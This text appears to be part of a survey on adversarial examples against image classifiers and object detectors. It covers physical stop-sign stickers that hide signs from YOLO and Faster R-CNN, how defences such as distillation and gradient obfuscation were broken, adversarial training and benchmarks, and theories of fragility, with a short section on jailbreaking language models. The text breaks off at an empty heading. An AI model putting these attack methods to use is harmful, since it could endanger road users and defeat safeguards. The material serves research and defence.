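Two months later, three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), produced such an example in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed stop signs from an approaching camera and optimised a pattern to lower Faster R-CNN's stop-sign score across many frames. A tiny change could hide a sign in a single image, but a pattern that worked across distances and angles had to be conspicuous.

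Lu and colleagues printed three such patterns and filmed them beside a smaller genuine sign. The two milder patterns made little difference. Faster R-CNN detected the most extreme one in 78 of 209 frames (37%) and the genuine sign in 151 of 205 (74%). Most of this gap came from videos with trees behind the signs, where the rates were 17% and 92%. Against the sky they were 49% and 63%, and the detector found the altered sign in 48 of the 51 close-up frames. Stickers covering only part of the sign rarely worked. Lu and colleagues concluded that a detector's need to find a box around the object acts as a natural defence.

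Lu and colleagues also tried to clean up the digital images by halving the resolution and then restoring it. The detector then found the sign again in all ten images with a faint, single-image perturbation. For the bold patterns that worked across views, detections rose only from 12 to 27 out of 260. They suspected that faint changes work by adding up many small effects, which any disturbance can upset, while bold ones work because the network recognises something in them.

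In the same month, the road-sign group reported that stickers could hide a stop sign from YOLO, in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). The note gave few details. The full account was Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They had kept most of their earlier method but replaced the loss with the highest stop-sign probability in any box $b$ of any grid cell $s$:

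$$J_d(x, y) = \max_{s,\, b} \ P\big(s, b, y, f(x)\big)$$

Lowering this maximum below the threshold hides the sign in every box at once. Their first patterns failed when the sign moved elsewhere in the picture, so the program also placed and rotated the sign at random during the search. They tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, designing both against YOLO. The table shows the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign.

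| Detector | Place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

Eykholt and colleagues gave no matching figures for an unaltered sign, so the detectors' ordinary mistakes may account for some of the misses. Faster R-CNN was also easier to fool because its detections counted only at 80% confidence or more. The videos began 30 feet from the sign, about a second away at 20 mph, so they leave out the earlier part of the approach, when a driver would normally start to brake.

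A separate group, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), ran a better-controlled test in *ShapeShifter*. They used EOT against Faster R-CNN and changed only the red part of the sign, so that people could still read the word "STOP". They put each printed sign next to a genuine one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away, at 5 to 15 mph. They counted any detection with at least 30% confidence.

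| Aim of the attack | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 |
| Any error | 367 | 0 | – |

Faster R-CNN detected the genuine sign in every frame but recognised the altered signs in only one of 1,217 frames. In most of the other frames, it found nothing where the altered sign stood. This result is the clearest answer to the argument about majority voting. The alterations were conspicuous, though, and Chen and colleagues admitted that one sign looked as if someone had painted a baseball or tennis ball in the corner.

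### From a detector to a car

By mid-2018, researchers could build physical examples that misled a classifier or a detector from most distances and angles, if they knew the network and accepted a visible change. This answered the question that Lu and colleagues had asked a year earlier. The sceptics were right that attacks optimised for one image fail when the camera moves, and nobody had shown a nearly invisible physical change that hid a sign from a detector the whole time a camera approached it.

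Attacks on unknown networks remained unreliable. Chen and colleagues tested seven other detectors on photographs of their signs taken from 15 positions. Six of the detectors found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the sign designed to cause any error. The "person" sign was more effective, with three of the seven detectors finding a stop sign in four photographs or fewer. In Eykholt's outdoor tests, the attack was also much less effective against Faster R-CNN than against YOLO, the network it was designed for.

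A real car does more than run a detector on separate frames. Eykholt and colleagues stressed that they had attacked the detector in isolation, and they called the effect on a complete control system an open question. The timing of errors also matters, not just their number. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) reported in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* that the detectors recognised the stickered sign only from 3 to 4 feet away. At 20 mph, a car covers 4 feet in about a seventh of a second, so a correct detection at that distance would come too late to help.

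Cars can also track objects from one frame to the next. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes attacks harder but that carefully made examples still work. Researchers still often simulate stickers instead of using real ones. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) tested new sign designs only against simulated attacks, on the grounds that printing errors and camera noise would probably make real stickers less effective. Chen and colleagues doubted that many working systems used a ready-made detector like theirs. Researchers had to test vehicles sold to the public to find out how working systems would respond.

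## Defences that broke and one that held, 2015–2026

The classifiers and detectors in the road-sign dispute had no defences against attack. By then researchers had been proposing defences for several years. Most of these stopped the attacks their designers tried, but adversarial examples still existed and a better attack could find them.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported very strong results for an early defence based on distillation, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Distillation was originally a way to pass on what a large network has learned to a smaller one. The small network trains on the large one's output probabilities, say 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1, instead of on the bare label "7". Papernot and colleagues used two networks of the same size. They expected training on probabilities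 to make the second network's output change less sharply when an image changed slightly.

Both networks train with a modified softmax that divides every logit $z_i$ by a constant $T$, called the temperature:

$$\text{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature, such as 100, pushes the probabilities closer together. After training, the second network runs at a temperature of 1. Papernot and colleagues tested this network with a targeted attack that alters a few pixels at a time. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and the gradients it relied on shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

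In July 2016, the same month that report came out, Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation with a slightly modified version of a standard attack (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, 2016). The attack made the network give 96.4% of MNIST digits the label they chose, and it changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

In a longer paper a month later, Carlini and Wagner explained what had gone wrong. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. When the temperature is set back to 1, the softmax receives these larger logits undivided. If an ordinary network's top logit exceeds the next by 5, the second class has a probability of just under 1%. Making the logits 100 times larger raises that gap to 500 and lowers the probability to about $10^{-217}$. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero,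 and the gradient usually does too.

L-BFGS and DeepFool failed because they had no gradient to follow. Dividing the logits by $T$ again restores the gradient and makes L-BFGS work. FGSM still failed after this correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner also designed an attack that avoids the problem. For a target label $t$, its $L_2$ version solves

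$$\min_\delta \ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the list of logits. The function $f$ measures how far the target's logit trails the highest of the others. It works on the logits themselves, so rounding in the softmax cannot flatten it. With $\kappa = 0$ the attack stops pushing once the target catches up, while a larger $\kappa$ makes it continue until the target is well ahead.

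The constant $c$ balances the two terms, as in the L-BFGS attack. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of $f$ and found that $c$ was hard to set for those based on probabilities. The slope of one such version was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ near the closest adversarial example, so no single $c$ could balance the two terms throughout the search.

To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack searches over a new variable $w$ and sets

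$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

which lies in that range whatever $w_i$ is.

Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image they tried, with and without distillation. For randomly chosen targets, distillation raised the average $L_2$ change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is proportionally large, but a change of 0.60 spread over a 32 × 32 colour image comes to less than three brightness levels per value. They also made high-confidence examples on an undefended network and found that these transferred to the distilled one, so an attacker could get past the defence without using its gradient.

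### Hiding the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference. Researchers had argued that all nine were robust to white-box attacks, but had not proved it. Like distillation, seven of the nine relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, which Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients.

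A defence can shatter the gradient by adding a step that has no usable slope. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel then either has no effect or flips a whole digit. Athalye and colleagues got round this with backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attack runs the real network forwards, but when it computes the gradient, it replaces the awkward step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Some defences clean up the image with a step $g$ that barely alters it, such as JPEG compression. For these, the attack can simply ignore $g$ on the way back:

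$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x = \hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}$$

Randomness also makes the gradient unreliable. One defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was misleading for the next. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle, defeated the defence by averaging the gradient over a sample of draws.

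In very long calculations, the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. PixelDefend used a generative model to turn each suspicious image into a more typical one before classification, and its designers thought gradients would be too difficult to compute through this process. The BPDA attack skipped the process when computing gradients. For other cases, Athalye and colleagues proposed rewriting the problem in variables that avoid the long calculation.

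The table compares what some of the designers reported with what Athalye and colleagues measured.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
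| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

Athalye and colleagues counted six of the seven defences that hid their gradients as completely broken. One of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples that its designers had not intended as a defence. The seventh, Defense-GAN, was only partially broken, by an attack that succeeded 45% of the time. The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training, and neither performed more than a point below its designers' claims.

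A defence may be hiding its gradient if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, or if a black-box attack beats a white-box one. Attack success should also rise with the budget and eventually reach 100%, because an attacker who can change every pixel value by half the range can turn any picture plain grey. Yet Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Biggio and colleagues had met the same problem in 2013, when flat scores made their neural networks look hard to evade.

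*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that random defences can be more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying, and that the randomness was often not needed for robustness.

### Adversarial training

The defence that held up was an old one, training on adversarial examples, but with a stronger attack to generate them. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to make new adversarial examples throughout training and weighted them equally with clean images. Their MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that when the allowed changes are large, a network trained this way can learn to recognise the narrow set of changes FGSM makes and still have no resistance to attacks with more steps.

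Mądry and colleagues started from a statement of what a robust network should achieve:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The part in brackets is the attacker's usual problem, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to keep the resulting worst-case loss low on average. If the worst-case loss were close to zero for every image, no allowed attack could succeed.

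Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

This is essentially Kurakin's basic iterative method with a random starting point, and the projection $\Pi$ does the work of the clip function. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 of the 255 brightness levels, training repeats this procedure:

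1. Start from a random point within the budget around each image in the batch.
2. Compute the input gradient and move every pixel value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original back to that limit.
4. After seven such moves, adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.

Seven moves of 2 levels can carry a value across most of the allowed range, which is 16 levels wide.

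PGD might still miss the worst change. To see how often that happened, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture was based on experiments and not proved, but it explains why training against one attack gave resistance to many others.

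Network size mattered more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A robust decision boundary has to go around a box of altered versions of each image, so it needs a more complicated shape than a boundary that only separates the original images. Small MNIST networks trained with PGD assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks learned well from clean images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the layers of a standard network ten times as wide.

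The wide CIFAR-10 network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. The paper's MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and invited others to attack both networks.

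### A common test

The most convincing test of a defence is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of that defence, but designing one takes time and skill. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which instead runs four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four makes the model misclassify it.

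Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same if a defence multiplies all the logits by 100. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the resulting scores, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the suite's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models and found many published figures to be over 10 percentage points too high.

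In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard. It accepts only models that have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation loop for each input. These conditions correspond closely to the three ways of hiding a gradient, which they exclude, but Croce and colleagues make an exception for defences with proofs. They invite others to submit stronger attacks, and they rank each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

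The table shows the best robust accuracy among the models they distribute, for CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in $L_\infty$.

| Best model by the end of | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2024 record still stood in June 2026, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed the same model in first place. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, is only about 42.7%. On ImageNet, with a smaller budget of 4/255, the best models had reached about 59.6% by 2024.

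AutoAttack can still overestimate a defence's robustness. MeanSparse adds a step to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 75.28%, which would have been a record. RobustBench now lists it at 73.10%, because a version of PGD that used BPDA found more errors. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack lowered its accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25% and moved it out of first place. These corrections are much smaller than those of 2018, but they are as large as many of the improvements researchers report.

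### What the protection costs

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each PGD step needs its own gradient calculation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that the usual 10-step attack multiplies the computation in a training step by nine.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, for reasons researchers still dispute. Mądry's wide network scored 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training, about eight points more than after adversarial training. The leading robust model is now only about one point behind the leaderboard's undefended network. But that network is an old design, and the best ordinary classifiers now get nearly every CIFAR-10 image right. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of this loss of accuracy, cautions that comparisons with the best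 ordinary classifiers mix the effect of adversarial training with differences in network design. Combining an ordinary network with a robust one can recover some of the loss. MixedNUTS, which does this, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy.

Adversarial training may not protect a network against changes it never saw in training. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly labelled 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly labelled between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which does help on average across the benchmark's types of blur, noise and weather.

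Deliberate attacks of several kinds are harder to defend against. *Auto-ART* describes MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 defended models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst of these for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. Training against one norm at one budget gives real protection against that threat but is a poor basis for claims about attackers in general, as the simulated eyeglass attacks had already suggested.

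### Would more computing solve it?

Most of the recent gains came from larger networks and more training images, many of them synthetic. Bartoldson and colleagues set out to measure how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas to the resulting losses. For synthetic images as good as real ones, one of the formulas is

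$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but $E$ remains however large they become. The fit also suggested that $N$ and $D$ should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record-holder had been too large for its data. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computing, beat it by 71.59% to 70.69%. A larger run then set the 73.71% record.

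The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. The record-setting model took a little over $10^{21}$. The estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude and covers one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could make it irrelevant.

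To find out why accuracy might level off, three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 adversarial images that had fooled the record model. They judged 727 of them invalid, meaning roughly that the original label no longer fitted what they could see. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like a different class, so most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If people recognised all the other test images, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

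Three researchers from one team are a very small sample, and some of the images were hard for them even before the attack. But their accuracy was 25% higher on the clean versions, so the result still shows that a budget of 8/255 can sometimes change what a person sees, even in 32 × 32-pixel pictures. To get a perfect score on the standard benchmark, a network would therefore have to give some labels that people would reject.

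### From classifiers to vision-language models

GPT-4 is a newer type of model that takes both images and text and can answer in free text. It recognised 44.12% of the 2,629 images, while the three people averaged about 64%. The images were designed to fool a small classifier, so this result is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would perform against an attack aimed at it directly. *Auto-ART* reports that researchers who attacked agents built on such models found systematic weaknesses in how the agents connected words to parts of an image and in how they used tools.

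Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the move to large language models has made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier has a clear aim, which is to produce a wrong label. Limiting how much the attack can change the picture makes sense because the right label depends on the original. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Such content should never appear, whatever the input, so there is no original to stay close to and no natural limit on the change. "Harmful" also has no exact definition. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, which can make mistakes or be attacked itself.

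Rando and colleagues also point out that searching for attacks has become less reliable. Gradients led to strong attacks on image classifiers because pixel values can change smoothly. But text consists of separate symbols, and people working by hand still find better attacks on language models than programs do. An evaluator who cannot search well for the worst input can overestimate a defence, much as designers did in 2018 when they tested theirs with weak attacks. Image inputs to a vision-language model do allow gradient attacks if the attacker has the model's parameters, but success is still hard to define. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

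Rando and colleagues consider several objections, including some researchers' view that the field is finally working on real security problems instead of toy ones, and others' observation that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that models may be improving against typical attacks, but see little improvement against the worst ones. They want researchers who aim at scientific understanding to choose narrow, exactly defined problems, even though one such problem, small changes to images, remains unsolved after more than a decade. The CIFAR-10 record supports both points. Progress has been slow and expensive, but a fixed limit on the size of the changes and a common test made it possible to tell which defences had worked.

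## Why the fragility exists: competing explanations, 2018–2026

A decade of defences has made neural networks harder to fool, but no network resists small input changes as well as people do, and researchers still disagree about why. If the geometry of high-dimensional spaces causes the weakness, every classifier will share it, but if it comes from the training data or from how networks learn, researchers may be able to correct it.

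### Almost everything is near a boundary

Shrinking the radius of a 1,000-dimensional ball by 1% removes 99.996% of its volume, so a random point in the ball almost certainly lies very close to the surface. Several theories apply the same idea to the regions that a classifier assigns to each label.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, trained networks to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A classifier can separate the two perfectly by measuring distance from the centre. But Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier mislabels even a small share of a sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is small, and shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the dimension $d$ grows. With 1% errors on the inner sphere, that average distance is at most about 0.1, a third of the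 gap between the spheres.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a limit for every possible image classifier. They used an isoperimetric inequality, which limits how compact a set of a given size can be. Their argument has five steps:

1. Treat every possible image as a point, and link two images if they differ in just one colour value of one pixel. The number of links between two images is then the number of values that differ.
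2. Take any class that contains no more than half of all possible images. Let $S$ be the set of its images that keep their label whatever $k$ values an attacker changes.
3. Add to $S$ every image within $k$ links of it. All of these must also belong to the class, or the images in $S$ would not be safe.
4. In a space like this, even the most compact set grows quickly. For images with $N$ values and $k = c\sqrt{N} + 2$, the enlarged set is more than $e^{2c^2}/2$ times as large as $S$.
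5. The enlarged set has to fit inside the class, so $S$ makes up less than $2e^{-2c^2}$ of the class.

For 299 × 299 colour images and $c = 2$, fewer than 0.07% of the images in the class can resist an attacker who changes up to 1,038 of the 268,203 values. Another of Dai and Gifford's bounds, for images with 256 brightness levels, gives the same share for an $L_2$ change of about 8, which is half the $L_2$ size of a shift of 8/255 in every value.

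Dai and Gifford point out that the theorem also covers people, provided that people would leave at least half of all possible images unlabelled. That is a safe assumption, because nearly all possible images look like static. Dai and Gifford's example of a small change that matters to people is a line drawing of a parachute added to a photograph, which alters relatively few pixels.

The theorem's limit applies equally to people, so it cannot explain why networks fail where people succeed. The theorem also gives equal weight to all possible images. Even among the images that a person would label "panda", most would show pandas almost hidden by noise, and only a negligible share would be ordinary photographs. A classifier could therefore resist small changes to every photograph ever taken without contradicting the theorem.

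### Do natural images fit the assumptions?

Shafahi and colleagues (2019), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allowed the images in a class to follow their own distribution. They proved that a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an $L_2$ distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi \varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

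Here $U$ is the class's highest density anywhere in the space of images. When the class is spread widely, $U$ is moderate and the probability is close to 1. Packing the class into a tiny region makes $U$ so large that the formula gives a number below zero, which guarantees nothing.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how tightly real classes are packed by fitting a box around each class in three image collections. They wrote the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of values in an image. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. The formula is informative only if $\lambda$ is below about $\pi$ times the mean squared change per value. In successful attacks, that mean was typically 0.0001 or less. Most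 of the images in the boxes were altered copies of a few hundred originals, so the boxes were probably too small, which would inflate $\lambda$. But $\lambda$ was over a thousand times the formula's limit, so this error is unlikely to matter.

Tight packing means that the geometric theorems do not settle whether a robust classifier for photographs exists. For one to exist, the classes must also be far enough apart.

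Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked networks trained on the same pictures at four resolutions, and found that higher resolution made attacks easier. Fooling one adversarially trained network on 90% of the seed images took a typical change per value of about 6.6 brightness levels at 64 × 64 pixels, but only 1.2 at 400 × 400. However, the larger images have 39 times as many values, and the total $L_2$ size of the change was about the same, at 2.9 and 3.2. The linear account predicts this too, because a change of fixed $L_2$ size is smaller per value when it is spread over more values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore leave open whether the images' geometry or the networks' design is responsible.

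### Useful patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that fragile networks are doing exactly what their training rewards. A network trained for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any number computed from an image, such as how furry it looks. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

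$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

To show that such features exist, they altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the images would simply look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

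In one version, they chose the wrong labels at random. In the other, they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled as frogs. A network that learned what dogs look like from the second version would call real dogs frogs and do worse than chance. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

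| Training images | CIFAR-10, Ilyas | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas | CIFAR-10, Crawford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Altered, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

The new networks had evidently learned something from the faint perturbations that also helps classify real photographs. This would explain transfer, since networks trained on similar images would learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images with fixed labels. The designs that learned more from these images were also more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

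The journal *Distill* published a set of replies in August 2019. In one, Gabriel Goh found that, with random labels, a little visible information about the new class leaks into the altered images. This leakage explains only a small part of the accuracy, and it cannot explain the result with fixed labels, where visible features point to the wrong class.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it too classified ordinary test images. Wallace treats the original experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Wrong labels chosen by a network can reveal what that network has learned, much as output probabilities do in distillation. High test accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the perturbations than it first appears.

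Preetum Nakkiran designed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way, and showed that a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy was 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with fixed ones. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, but argue that useful, fragile features are enough to keep networks vulnerable.

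Crawford and colleagues call adversarial examples that don't depend on features "adversarial bugs". They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how far each example shifted the copies' average output. They counted an example as a bug if the shift was less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, because it then probably exploited a quirk of one network. Bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The cut-off is arbitrary, and there is no sharp line between the two kinds. But the results suggest that both sides of the 2019 debate were right about different attacks, and that most attacks depend on features at the budget most defences use.

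### Too little data or too few parameters

Robustness may take more data to learn than accuracy does. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied two overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. They proved that one training example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, while a robust one needs a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$.

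Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, reached a similar conclusion about the size of the model. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisily labelled examples almost perfectly, its Lipschitz constant must be at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit $n$ training examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the number of values in each example. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, $nd$ is about 154 million. The requirement may be lower, because photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

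Adversarially trained networks have improved with synthetic images and larger designs, which supports both results. But Bubeck and Sellke's law gives only a minimum network size, and ordinary training of a large enough network may still not find the smooth solution. The law also assumes that the data are spread out as isoperimetric arguments require, which is doubtful for photographs. The formulas fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues do not predict that more data and parameters would eliminate the errors.

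### Must robustness cost accuracy?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built a problem in which no classifier can have both high accuracy and robustness. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and the attacker cannot reverse it. Many other features are each weakly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, each with an average of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. Their mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can shift the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the sign almost always wrong.

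Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability $p$, any classifier with accuracy $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate in both cases.

The conflict arises because, in the remaining 5% of cases, only fragile evidence points to the right label. Photographs may be different, since people recognise them accurately despite faint changes. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a closely related problem with a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust solution. For that problem, ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile boundary, and only adversarial training finds the robust one.

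In practice, the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs has shrunk as robust networks have improved, which is more consistent with a shortage of data or a flaw in the training method than with an unavoidable trade-off.

### Fragile before training

Training data cannot explain fragility in a network with random weights, because the network has not learned any features. Earlier theorems showing that such networks are fragile mostly covered fully connected ones. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a similar result for convolutional networks, the type long used for images.

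Their theorem concerns a network that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of constant length changes the sign with a probability of at least 95% over the random weights. For a typical image with $N$ values, this step is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the image's length. No attack could succeed with a much smaller change, because even a random linear classifier requires one of that order.

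The proof follows the same outline as the 2021 proof for two-layer networks. It shows that the output is small and that the gradient is large and steady enough for one step to carry the output past zero. The main addition is a limit on how much a random convolutional layer can stretch its input, which helps show that the gradient stays steady.

"Most" in the title refers to networks with random, untrained weights. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of layers that do not widen too much from one to the next, a large enough image, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ordinary ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel expect similar methods to work for it. The result shows that these networks are fragile before training, but not whether training preserves that weakness or creates a new one.

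### Feature compression

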